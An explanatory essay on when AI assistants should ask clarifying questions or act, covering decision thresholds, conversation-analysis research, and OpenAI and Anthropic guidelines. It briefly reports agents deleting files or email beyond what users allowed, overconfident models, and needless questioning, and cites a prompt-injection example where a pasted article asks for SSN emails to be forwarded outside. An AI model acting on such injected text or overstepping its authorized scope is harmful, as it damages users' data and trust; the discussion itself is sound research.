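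Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, using 100 tasks for each combination of model, method and benchmark. He made half of the tasks underspecified by removing details. For example, a request for a black leather item lost its color and material, and "put a clean mug on the desk" became "put a mug somewhere". The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of underspecified tasks in which the model asked.

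| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score, not remembered between steps | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, remembered | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate request uncertainty and action confidence | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Separating the two numbers clearly improved on a single score, but Matsnev didn't compare the method with the simpler policy of always asking. When half the tasks are underspecified, that policy gets an F1 of about 0.67. The new method roughly equals that on household tasks and falls well short of it on shopping tasks, where it was right about whether to ask only 49 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.1 asked in about one in ten of the underspecified shopping tasks. Always asking scores well partly because F1 penalizes needless questions only lightly, but these models plainly had trouble judging when a request was incomplete.

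The task success rate fell slightly, from 28.6 percent with the first method to 27.0 percent with the third. Matsnev attributes this to the extra reporting, which uses up reasoning that could have gone into the task. But with about 2,500 runs per method, a difference this small could be due to chance.

The fixed threshold of 0.5 is a bigger weakness. It ignores L, so it stays the same whether a mistake means buying the wrong shirt or wiping a disk. Request uncertainty is better used as one input to the rule than as a replacement for it. Giving the model more time to think isn't a reliable solution either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when they reasoned more.

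### What the calculation leaves out

The rule is least reliable where the stakes are highest. Suppose a model's stated confidence that the user wants permanent deletion is 99.9 percent, but such statements are right only 95 percent of the time. The stated figure exceeds the threshold of 0.998, so the model would delete the files without asking, losing 30 minutes per decision on average to save a one-minute question. Errors of this size are plausible. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate with every method and on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Those figures measure success at whole tasks, not at interpreting requests, but they give no reason to trust a stated 99.9 percent. An assistant can avoid the problem by choosing actions for which p hardly matters, such as moving the files to the bin while the user is away.

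Losses are hard to estimate too. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that there is no obvious scale for comparing a long-winded answer, which wastes time, with breaking down the wrong door, which may be irreversible. People don't seem to weigh such losses very precisely either. In the second experiment, about 120 participants rated how likely they would be to ask in response to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" A second cabinet raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, and a third made no further difference. Making mistakes more serious raised it by only 4 or 5 points. These were ratings of imaginary scenes, but they suggest that people ask as soon as there is any real doubt and adjust only a little for what is at stake.

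Measuring losses in minutes of the user's time also ignores losses to other people. The old backups may contain a colleague's only copy of a project, and the user may not know or care. The off-switch game and REVOIR have the same gap, since both define success as what is good for the user. An assistant that shares a machine or a calendar with several people should add their losses to L, which will usually mean acting less and checking more.

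Each additional question can burden the user more than the last. Dong and colleagues penalize every question equally, but acknowledge that this is a simplification and that too many questions frustrate users and erode their trust. If the tenth question of the day causes the user 3 minutes of irritation, the threshold for using the bin falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Tired users are also more likely to approve things without reading them, which makes each answer less useful. Wang and colleagues show that when one person supervises several agents, no agent can judge the value of its question from its own task alone, because a question that is worth asking in isolation may delay a more urgent one. In their simulations, a policy that considered pairs of tasks cut total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

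Finally, some actions need the user's consent however small the expected loss. As in agency law, a good guess that the user would happily pay $5 for more storage doesn't give the assistant authority to spend the money. The assistant should check for consent before it calculates anything, rather than set L to infinity for such actions. There is always a small chance that it has misread even a clear "yes", so an infinite loss would forbid the action forever. *Proactive Service Agents* allows for this check by keeping authorization separate from belief, so an answer can be valuable because it grants permission, even if the assistant learns nothing new about what the user wants. Summer Yue told her email agent not to act until she said so. That settled whether it should ask, and no estimate of her preferences could have justified the deletions.

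## Wording the question and the alternatives to asking

An assistant that decides to ask still has to word the question well, and one that decides to act should tell the user how it interpreted the request. Suppose a user writes "Disk nearly full again. Those old backups..." and the assistant checks the disk and finds 14 backups from before January. It could reply in five ways.

| Reply | Wording | Best when |
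|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What would you like me to do about the old backups?" | The assistant has no good guess, or too many to list |
| Choice between readings | "Should I delete the 14 backups from before January or move them to the external drive?" | Two or three readings are likely and lead to different actions |
| Permission question | "Shall I permanently delete the 14 backups from before January? I couldn't restore them." | One reading is likely and a mistake would be costly |
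| Stated assumption, then action | "I took this as a request to free up space, so I'm moving the 14 backups from before January to the external drive. I can move them back." | A mistake would be cheap and easy to undo |
| Read-only step, then a question | "The 14 backups from before January take up half the disk, and I can't find other copies. Shall I move them to the external drive?" | The assistant can quickly find out something that affects the answer |

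The open question doesn't push the user toward any answer, but it makes the user write out the request. A user who thought the hint was obvious may conclude that the assistant missed it, as people did with the robot that took everything literally. Some users also know too little to answer well. They may have forgotten that an external drive is connected, so they wouldn't think of having the backups moved there.

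If the assistant states its assumption and acts on it, the user doesn't have to answer a question, but the statement protects only users who read it. The assistant should therefore put the assumption at the start of the message and explain how to reverse the action. Taking the read-only step first improves most of the other replies, because an assistant that has counted the backups can say exactly which ones it means.

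### Why people answer hints with offers

A permission question is a kind of offer, and people often respond to hints with offers in ordinary talk. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of such talk turn by turn, call a remark that leads up to a request a *pre-request*. Kendrick and Drew (2014), in *The putative preference for offers over requests*, quote Harvey Sacks, a founder of the field, on the advantage of a pre-request that draws an offer: "If you get an offer you need not make a request."

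Hints give the hearer more freedom than requests do. Kendrick and Drew (2016), in *Recruitment*, compared the ways people get help with practical tasks, using about 300 cases from video recordings of friends, families and colleagues. They found that a request obliges the hearer to help, while a report of trouble only creates an opportunity to help and leaves the hearer to think of a solution. "Disk nearly full again" is a report of trouble, so an assistant that responds with an offer is doing what people commonly do.

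In one recording, three housemates are cooking, and Kerry complains that she has to eat in front of the researchers' camera. James asks, "should we put it off now", then adds "for a bit" and suggests putting it back on in about twenty minutes. He has told her what he would do, for how long, and how it would end. When the transcript ends, Kerry hasn't answered and James is already walking toward the camera. Acting without her answer does little harm because he can easily switch the camera on again.

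In another, Travis is signing a form on his knee and mutters "oh god". Kevin holds out a stack of papers for him to lean on and says "you want that". Travis declines with "no. I'll cope." He has let Kevin see that he is in difficulty without asking for anything, and he can turn down the help briefly.

People help without offering first when the help is trivial. When Becky gets up from a board game to answer the phone, Shannon slides her chair out of the way without being asked, then asks, "can you get past?" Acting first and checking afterward makes sense here because asking would take longer than moving the chair. For the same reason, an assistant can state an assumption and act on it when the action takes little effort and can be undone.

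Some conversation analysts have claimed that people generally prefer offers to requests. Stephen Levinson suggested something similar in 1983, and Emanuel Schegloff made the fullest case in 2007, arguing that people put off requests until late in a conversation, surround them with excuses and disguise them as other things. Kendrick and Drew checked this against 58 offers and 39 requests in telephone calls. Requests were most common near the start of a call and offers toward the end, the opposite of what Schegloff's claim implies. Callers also explained and disguised their offers, since an offer can leave the other person owing a favor or imply that they need help.

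An assistant can justify a permission question by the finding that people often respond to reported problems by offering help, but not by the broader claim that people would always rather receive an offer than make a request. Even the evidence for the narrower finding comes mostly from small favors between people who know each other. Users don't owe an assistant anything for its help, as they would a friend, so its offers are probably easier to refuse.

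Kendrick and Drew also point out that an offer requires a good guess. Gordon phones Norm, asks whether he is going out that night, and then asks for a lift. Norm could have offered the lift after the first question, but only if he was fairly sure why Gordon was asking. Gordon might instead have wanted to know who else was coming or to arrange a drink beforehand.

A permission question suits a hint with one likely reading because it shows the user how the assistant took the hint and lets them correct it before anything happens. Suppose moving the old backups is the most likely reading, based on a record of what the user chose in the spring. The assistant can ask, "Shall I move the old backups to the external drive, as in the spring?" If the guess is right, the user can just say "yes", which gives the explicit consent that the hint didn't. A user who was only complaining can say no without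 having to take back a request.

### Alexa's offers

Amazon built this kind of offer into its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon says the feature infers *latent goals*, which a customer's request implies but doesn't express. If a customer asks how long tea takes to steep, Alexa can answer that five minutes is a good place to start, then ask, "Would you like me to set a timer for five minutes?"

The wording is good because Alexa answers the question first, so a customer who wanted only the information gets it right away. Alexa then makes an offer that specifies both the action and its extent. If it had set the timer without asking, it would have treated a question as an order, though in this case the mistake would have been harmless.

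According to VentureBeat, a model finds these goals by looking for requests that often follow one another. One of its measures is *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how likely a request is in a particular context with how likely it is across all of Alexa's traffic. For the timer, this is

log [ P(timer | tea question) / P(timer) ]

Suppose 20 percent of people who ask about tea go on to set a timer, compared with 1 percent of users overall. The ratio of 20 shows a strong association, but four out of five people who ask about tea still don't set a timer. A high score therefore justifies an offer at most. The model also uses other evidence, such as whether the two requests share a value like the five minutes.

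The system sometimes made bad guesses. Gizmodo reports that early prototypes responded to requests for chicken recipes by asking, "Do you want me to play chicken sounds?" The offer and the request are both about chickens, but the sounds have nothing to do with cooking dinner, so the offer breaks the maxim of relation. Amazon said that the feature had increased customers' engagement with some developers' apps. That shows that some people accepted the offers, but not how many found them annoying. The Alexa users in the earlier laboratory study particularly disliked suggestions they hadn't asked for.

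When a reporter for The Spoon tried the question about tea, Alexa didn't offer a timer. The same article imagines Alexa responding to a recipe request by offering to order the ingredients, preferably from an Amazon grocery store. Such an offer could be useful, but Amazon would also profit if the user accepted. An assistant should offer what the user is likely to want, and counting accepted offers is a poor way to test that when the company chooses what to offer.

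### What a permission question should contain

Grice's maxims apply to the assistant's words as well as the user's. By the maxim of relation, the assistant should ask only about things that affect its next action. If it is about to move the backups, it may need to ask which ones, but it shouldn't ask how often the user wants to make backups in future.

Benotti (2009), in *Clarification Potential of Instructions*, offers a way to find the questions that matter. She studied recordings in which one person with a map directed a partner through a virtual world. In one randomly chosen dialogue, 29 of the 449 turns were requests for clarification. About 65 percent of these concerned the task, and only one was about not hearing properly. The pairs lost points for pressing the wrong buttons or putting things in the wrong cabinets, which Benotti thinks made them more willing to ask. They were also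 friends, so they had less need to worry about politeness.

Her method starts from the *preconditions* of an instruction, meaning whatever must be true before someone can carry it out. It has two steps:

1. A planning program works out how the hearer would make the preconditions true, using only what the hearer knows. To put a picture on the opposite wall, the hearer has to pick it up and walk over there. Benotti treats these unstated steps as implicatures of the instruction.
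2. The program tries the plan in an accurate model of the world. If a step fails, the hearer is likely to ask about it.

In the recording, the picture couldn't be picked up in the usual way, and the partner asked, "am I supposed to pick this thing?" The instruction for the backups, "move them to the external drive," can be carried out only if the drive is connected and has enough room. The assistant has no reason to mention these conditions if both are met, but if the drive is unplugged, it should ask the user to plug it in.

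Benotti also noticed that people ask about actions that have just become possible. After one partner pressed a button and a cabinet opened, he asked, "put it in this cabinet?", and the other confirmed. Similarly, if a user with a full disk plugs in an empty drive, an assistant could reasonably ask, "Shall I move the old backups to this drive?"

By Benotti's count, the framework accounts for 14 of the 19 questions about the task in that dialogue. Most of the others arose because someone had forgotten or didn't trust an earlier instruction. This result demonstrates the framework more than it tests it, because it comes from a single dialogue and she hadn't yet measured whether other people would classify the questions the same way. The method also needs a full description of the available actions and an instruction to start from. If the user only hints at a request, the assistant must choose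 an interpretation before it has any preconditions to check.

Benotti cites earlier researchers who recommend that a hearer in a task say what they understood and ask for confirmation, rather than ask the speaker to repeat themselves. This favors "Shall I move the backups?" over "What?", but doesn't show that asking permission is better than offering a choice. Benotti and Blackburn (2017), in *Modeling the clarification potential of instructions*, regard clarification questions as a built-in part of how language works rather than a necessary evil, so an assistant that asks a good one hasn't failed to understand the user.

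The maxim of manner calls for one short question with one meaning. "Shall I delete the old backups and set up a new schedule?" makes two proposals, so a user who wants only one can't answer yes or no. A user may answer "yes" to "Shall I delete or move them?" without saying which. "Would you mind if I deleted them?" is worse, because "no" strictly gives permission but a hurried user may type it to refuse.

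A question can also be too short. "Shall I go ahead?" doesn't say with what. The user may imagine the assistant moving a few files when it is about to delete all 14. Under agency law's reasonable-person test, a "yes" wouldn't then settle whether the user had authorized the deletion. A permission question needs to state the action, its extent and whether the user can undo it. Describing the files as "old" is too vague, because the user's hint left unclear which files that covers. The assistant should also mention any surprising fact that could change the answer, such as that one of the files is the only copy.

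If an indirect request is phrased as a question, the assistant may have to answer the question as well as act on the request. In *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, Briggs and Scheutz compare ways for a robot to answer indirect requests, weighing correctness, informativeness, brevity and politeness. They cite earlier studies in which people preferred replies that addressed both the literal and the intended meaning. "Yes. Here you go" seemed more polite and helpful than "here you go" alone.

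They also describe how this can go wrong. If someone asks a busy robot "Could you grab me a glass of water?" and it says "Yes. Sorry, I am busy", the "yes" sounds like a promise, which the robot then breaks. They suggest adding "but" to signal the change. Similarly, if an assistant only says "yes" to "Can you delete files on the server?", the user may think it is about to delete something. "Yes, I have permission to, but I haven't deleted anything. Did you want me to?" answers the question and makes clear that nothing has happened.

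### When several readings are likely

Naming one action is riskier when the user may well want another. When there was no record of the spring, the most likely reading of the full-disk message was deletion, at 52 percent. Asking "Shall I delete them?" would still work for most users, because those who want deletion can say yes and the 26 percent who want nothing done can say no. The other 22 percent, who want the backups moved or a report on them, would have to say no and then explain what they want.

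Some users may not bother to object when an assistant names an option they didn't have in mind. Kendrick and Drew describe a call in which Leslie asks Carrie whether her husband can drop her at Carrie's house, so that she and Carrie can ride together to an event. Carrie offers to collect Leslie from home instead. Leslie says no, her husband will bring her, but Carrie persists over several turns and Leslie gives way. Because Carrie pressed her, this isn't a clean test of what happens when someone merely names an option, but it does show that an offer can replace the speaker's own plan with the helper's.

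If a quarter of the users who wanted the backups moved, or wanted a report on them, agreed to deletion instead, nearly one in ten approved deletions would be unwanted. The quarter is a guess, but even a much smaller share would matter if the deletion were permanent. Users may agree because they take the proposal as advice and assume the assistant has checked that nobody needs the files.

In Kendrick and Drew's recordings, a student going to the bar seems to notice this problem halfway through offering his friend a drink. He says, "Do you want- what do you want?", dropping the question that would have named a drink and asking an open one. The open question works because anyone in a bar knows roughly what it sells. A computer user may not know what the assistant can do about the backups, so listing the possibilities is usually more helpful.

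*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) presents a model that answers each reading of a request in a single reply, rather than only listing the readings. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for example, the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. The model states each interpretation and writes the database query for it, so the user can pick the right one.

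They trained a small open model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens replies that earn a high reward. For ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of valid answers that the reply included. For clear questions, it was the share of the reply's answers that were valid, which penalized needless alternatives. The training data contained only correct answers, so nobody had to write out interpretations or clarifying questions.

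The table gives the percentage of ambiguous questions for which each method found every valid answer. One set of questions was about short passages of text and the other about databases.

| Method | Passages | Databases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, all readings in one reply | 61.0 | 74.1 |
| Trained model, open question to a simulated user | 55.3 | 63.4 |
| Same model before training, all readings in one reply | 45.5 | 3.8 |
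| Same model before training, ten separate answers | 18.7 | 0.0 |

Two much larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found every valid answer to only 16.0 and 14.5 percent of the database questions. The comparison favors the trained model because it was trained on questions from the same collection. Training also helped on a different set of databases, but by much less. There, the trained model found every answer 49.1 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent for the best untrained model in that test, which was far larger.

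The last row of the table describes a risk in estimating a reading's probability from repeated samples. Saparina and Lapata found that the model kept producing the same interpretation even when the question had others. Ten identical samples may therefore reflect the model's bias toward one reading rather than a clear request. To offer a choice, an assistant should list the possible readings together, because writing each one down makes it easier to generate a different one.

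The second row is weaker evidence against asking because nobody had trained the model to write clarifying questions, and another language model played the user. Some of the questions addressed the wrong ambiguity, and the simulated user sometimes left out a plausible answer. Real users might have done better or worse.

The trained model also treated clear questions as ambiguous. Only 41 percent of the answers it gave to clear questions about passages were correct, largely because it kept adding alternatives. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety matters, extra interpretations are better than silently choosing one. That is reasonable for answers a user only has to read, but for everyday requests, a list of unlikely readings wastes the user's time and may make the right one harder to find.

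Actions differ from answers because an assistant can't both delete the backups and keep them. It can still do the harmless part of each reading, such as reporting the sizes and checking whether the external drive has room, and then offer a choice based on what it found. Saparina and Lapata favor a list of options with room for a free reply, because the list may not include what the user meant. For the full disk, the assistant could ask, "I can move the 14 backups from before January to the external drive, or delete them permanently. Which would you prefer, or did you have something else in mind?"

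Letting users reply in their own words matters most when the user wanted nothing done. Offering only "move" and "delete" presupposes that the message was a request, which is what the assistant was unsure about.

### When users approve without reading

The permission question works only if the user thinks about it before answering. People who are asked many similar questions and nearly always say yes may start to do so automatically, much as the daughter in the Kentucky case signed the nursing home's papers without reading them.

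Automatic approval makes each "yes" less informative. Suppose the user wants deletion with probability 0.7 and always approves a deletion they want. Let f be the chance that they also approve one they don't want, because they didn't read the question. After a "yes", the probability that they want the deletion is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3f)

If f is zero, a "yes" is conclusive. If f is 0.1, the probability is 96 percent, and if f is 0.5, it is 82 percent. For someone who approves everything, it is 70 percent, the same as before the assistant asked. The assistant has then interrupted the user and learned nothing. It also has a record of consent, which makes the deletion look better justified than it was.

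We can't tell from the work on offers and ambiguous requests how quickly people reach that point. Kendrick and Drew looked at occasional offers between people, and Saparina and Lapata simulated their users. An absent-minded "yes" would count like any other in Amazon's engagement figures. f is therefore uncertain, and it probably depends on how often the assistant asks and how often the answer matters.

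Users are more likely to notice a permission question if the assistant asks less often about actions that are easy to undo. For example, it can move files to a recoverable place, tell the user, and save its questions for permanent deletion, payments and messages to other people. It can also group related actions into one question, as long as they carry the same kind of risk. One question about moving 14 backups is better than 14 questions, but if the list also includes a permanent deletion, the user may approve it along with the rest.

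A question that offers a choice has an advantage over a yes-or-no question because an automatic "yes" doesn't answer it. If the assistant asks whether to move or delete the backups, the user has to name one. People can still get into the habit of picking the first option, so the safer action should come first.

For a recurring task, the assistant can ask for standing permission: "When the disk is over 90 percent full, shall I always move backups older than six months to the external drive?" The user then answers once instead of every month. A yes allows the assistant to move the backups, but not to delete them when the external drive is full.

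## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their assistants to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents describing how they want their assistants to behave. The documents include general rules for when to ask and when to act, and they cover hints and incomplete requests. Their advice is close to what decision theory recommends, but it doesn't use numbers.

The newest version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from October 29, 2026, but most of its rules on asking and acting are older. OpenAI added principles on an agent's scope of autonomy and its side effects in September 2025 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Updates in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt mainly with other subjects, such as teenage users. The rules and examples below come from the version of October 27, 2025 (*Model Spec*, 2025), except where the text mentions the 2026 version. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates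 Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the newest version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It describes the character and conduct the company wants from its general-access Claude models.

Both documents describe how the companies intend their assistants to behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI about its current models. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules of this kind and found consistency gaps of up to 20 percent.

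### Messages without an instruction

Users sometimes send no instruction. They may paste an error message hoping for an explanation, code and test failures hoping for a fix, or an image hoping for a description. OpenAI says the assistant should try to work out what the user wants. If it can't, it should give a robust answer or a safe guess, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate".

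These examples work like prior probabilities. Someone who pastes only an error message more often wants it explained, while someone who includes the code probably wants the code fixed. In a chat, either guess is safe, because a user who gets the wrong kind of reply loses only the time it takes to read it.

An agent that can change the code needs to be more careful. When the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants an agent to minimize the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. On its own, this rule would make an agent too cautious, since doing nothing rarely causes irreversible harm. OpenAI balances it by telling the assistant to avoid unnecessary or trivial questions by default, and to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

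OpenAI gives quoted text no authority by default, so the assistant shouldn't obey an instruction in quoted error output. But people often paste text without quotation marks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to turn an article into an email for their team, and the pasted article ends with a request to search the user's mail for "SSN" and forward any matches to an outside address. The assistant should draft the email, point out the strange request and ask whether the user meant it. This is a good use of a question, because the assistant finishes the clear part and asks only about the part the user may not have written.

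OpenAI also has a rule for telling a follow-up from a change of subject, a problem Grice left open. If in doubt, the assistant should assume that the earlier context still matters, while considering cues such as how much time has passed. "That file is still there" therefore probably refers to the clear-out if the user writes it two minutes later, but this is less clear if the user writes it the next morning. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that users may not know which parts are still available to the model.

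### Limits on what an agent may do

OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user tells it to "clean up my desktop". The imperative makes it clear that the user wants something done, but "clean up" could mean sorting the files, putting them away or removing the junk. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. Deleting everything fits almost none of the possible meanings, while sorting the files into folders fits several and is easy to undo.

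In another example, a user is having difficulties with a peer. The assistant may suggest ways to approach the peer, but it must never message the peer on its own, even if that might solve the problem. OpenAI forbids this because an assistant mustn't pursue goals in ways that the instructions don't directly state or logically dictate.

Taken literally, that standard would rule out acting on almost any hint. Nothing in "Disk nearly full again. Those old backups..." logically dictates moving the backups, even if the user had them moved in the spring. But the same passage tells the assistant to interpret instructions using context, background knowledge and the user's history. The strict wording makes most sense as a warning against adding new goals. It shouldn't stop an assistant from recognizing an indirect request.

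For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a *scope of autonomy* that the assistant and the user both understand. It specifies which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the assistant must stop for approval. A product's settings can establish part of this scope. If a user switches on "auto-apply code" and asks the assistant to fix a memory leak, the assistant can edit the file without asking because the user has already allowed automatic edits.

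In the London example, a user wants a business trip from San Francisco to London for March 15–18, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and adds "Go ahead and book everything through my saved travel account." The assistant still checks the scope of the task with the user before booking. It proposes to arrive on March 15 and return on March 18, prefer non-stop flights, spend up to $4,000 and finish the reservations within 24 hours.

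The assistant has reason to ask even though the user has already told it to go ahead, because the user gave no budget and the dates are less clear than they seem. Flights from San Francisco usually land in London the next day, so someone who needs to be there on March 15 normally has to leave on March 14. The summary lets the user correct either point before the assistant spends any money, and a single question covers all the bookings. However, the assistant made up the $4,000 limit, and a user in a hurry might approve a larger budget than they would have chosen.

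Once the user and the assistant agree on a scope, the assistant must stay within it, even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. If it can't finish the task within that scope, it must ask for a broader one. OpenAI also recommends a semi-structured record of the permitted tools, the maximum cost and other limits, which the platform can enforce. Every scope must have a time limit, and any other agents the assistant uses must follow the same limits. A record kept outside the conversation might have preserved Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

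The scope can also be too narrow. OpenAI recognizes that if users have to confirm trivial actions, they may get used to confirming everything.

The email clean-up is a harder example because the user explicitly asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails from the last six months, as well as to unsubscribe from newsletters the user doesn't read. OpenAI counts starting immediately as a violation. The assistant should instead offer to list newsletters the user hasn't opened in months before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails so the user can recover them.

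The list is a good idea, because the assistant is only guessing which newsletters the user doesn't want, and some people keep newsletters to search later. The offer to archive is more debatable, because the user asked for deletion and archiving is milder. If the mail program keeps deleted messages recoverable for a month, the assistant could delete the obvious advertisements, say how to get them back, and ask only about the doubtful ones. OpenAI's preference for easily reversible actions would support this.

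### The October 2026 version

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version puts faithfulness to human intent first among five core values. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns against models reading instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

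OpenAI also changed the authority of its rule that agents should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. Nobody can override a *root* rule during a conversation, but users and developers can explicitly override a *user-level* rule. The rule on side effects was a root rule in 2025 and is now a user-level one, with clearer guidance on authorization, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

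Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he reports a view that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do. The new level still seems suitable for a rule about deletion. A user can waive the rule by writing "delete them all and don't check with me", but a hint isn't explicit enough. If OpenAI had made the rule a guideline, an assistant could have inferred permission from context.

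Several new examples concern instructions that the user gave earlier. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user tells the assistant to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, then asks for a chocolate fondant. The assistant should ask once and place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking, presumably because the user wasn't worried about that kind of order. Both orders are for sweets, so the assistant has to remember why the user gave the instruction.

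An assistant can also base an assumption on preferences it remembers. Infobae gives the example of a user comparing job offers who has said before that they want predictable hours. The assistant can take this into account without asking again, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. This works well for advice, because the user still chooses the job.

Another example resembles the Kentucky power of attorney. A user tells the assistant to get a $150 flight-change fee canceled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. Clubic reports that the assistant mustn't invent a death in the family. It must admit it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay the fee.

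Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples several considerations already point to the same answer, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The example of the invented death is open to this criticism, since lying to the airline would be wrong even if the user had wanted it. The fondant example is more instructive because the user's two instructions conflict and it isn't obvious which one to ignore.

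### Anthropic's preference for judgment

Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment in its models to giving them strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and it considers them most useful when mistakes would be severe or a model's judgment may not be reliable enough. Permanent deletion seems to meet both conditions, so a firm rule about it would fit this approach.

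The company also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. For example, a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person, could teach Claude that it cares more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. A rule to ask before every action could similarly teach the model to ask questions it could easily answer itself, so that the user would be responsible for any mistake.

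For ordinary requests, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want it to change the argument, so substantial changes to the content would be too liberal.

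In another example, Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about. The user presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out the other bugs, but it needn't fix them. Mentioning a bug takes one sentence, whereas fixing it may change code that the user wanted to leave alone. OpenAI similarly allows its assistant to give advice about a difficult peer but forbids it to message the peer.

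Anthropic warns Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. These instructions are sensible, but they leave unclear which ambiguities call for a question. The essay request, for example, doesn't specify how many sentences Claude may move, but few users would want to be asked about that.

Anthropic gives more specific guidance for long tasks that Claude carries out on its own. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to avoid it, such as asking a question while continuing with other work, or making clear, reversible choices. It should take particular care before a destructive action, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then. The calculation for a user who had gone home led to the same policy.

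### Instructions in products

Companies that build products on these models add their own instructions in a *system prompt*, which the model receives before the user's messages. Anthropic's prompting guide for developers has warned that a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" may get only suggestions when they wanted Claude to edit the file. The model treats "can you" as introducing a request, but it must still determine whether "suggest" has its usual meaning or is a polite way to ask for the edits.

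Offering suggestions is usually the safer guess, because the user can reply "yes, make them". But people who use a coding assistant all day may find the extra step tiresome. The guide therefore offers developers two alternative passages for the system prompt. One tells Claude to make changes by default and infer the most useful action if the request is unclear. The other tells it to provide only information or recommendations until the user clearly asks for changes.

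OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 contains similar text for developers who want fewer interruptions. The text tells the agent to proceed with the most reasonable assumption and document it, rather than ask the user to confirm it. The guide also recommends different thresholds for different tools, so that an agent asks at a much lower level of doubt before making a payment or deleting a file than before running a search.

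The advice about tools matters more than the general instruction to act. An assistant told only to take the most likely action might delete the old backups, but the same instruction can work well in a coding product that saves every version of a file. A developer who wants an assistant to act by default should limit that default to actions the assistant can undo.

Developers' instructions also have more authority than users' in OpenAI's scheme, and developers can explicitly override user-level rules. Because OpenAI moved the rule on side effects to the user level, a developer's instruction never to ask before acting may have more authority than it did before. Users might not know about the instruction, because they typically don't see the system prompt.

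### What the documents leave open

OpenAI relies more on ranked rules and Anthropic more on judgment. Both want an assistant to infer ordinary intentions, avoid needless questions and be most careful with actions it can't undo.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Give a robust answer or a safe guess, state assumptions, ask as appropriate | Avoid reading it too literally or too liberally; ask if the ambiguity is genuine |
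| Useful extra work | Seek approval if it falls outside the agreed scope | Point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them |
| Long task | Agree on limits first and stay within them | Avoid the cost of waiting where possible, but take special care before destructive actions |

The difference could matter if the disk is filling up overnight and the user has gone home. Suppose the user agreed to a scope that let the assistant inspect and compress files but not move them. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant would have to leave the backups where they are, even if a job failed as a result. Anthropic's advice to keep working through clear and reversible choices gives more support for moving them, though Claude would still have to consider why the user left that action out. This user may lose an hour under OpenAI's rule, but every user can know what the assistant won't do while they are away.

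If the user hasn't agreed to an explicit scope, both documents leave more to the assistant's judgment. OpenAI says that agreement on what an agent may do can be implicit. A user who has had the old backups moved to the same drive every month for a year has probably agreed in this way. If the assistant finds a record of only one such move, it has to judge whether that is enough to act on, because the user may have been dealing with a single emergency.

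## Training and testing an assistant to ask at the right times

OpenAI and Anthropic both want an assistant that asks when a request is genuinely unclear and otherwise does the task. A test of this needs both clear and unclear requests, because with only one kind, an assistant could get a perfect score by always asking or by never asking.

### Counting needless questions as well as missed ones

Suppose a tester writes 50 unclear requests, where the assistant should ask, and 50 clear ones, where it should act. Assistant A asks about 45 of each. Assistant B asks about 30 of the unclear requests and 5 of the clear ones.

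| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when the request was unclear | 90% | 60% |
| Acted when the request was clear | 10% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

A scores better on the unclear requests because it asks often, and it asks just as often when the request is clear. Its questions don't depend on whether anything is missing. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the first two rows, is 50 percent, the same as for an assistant that asks about everything. F1, the measure in Matsnev's experiments, doesn't count correct actions on clear requests, so the two assistants' F1 scores are much closer together.

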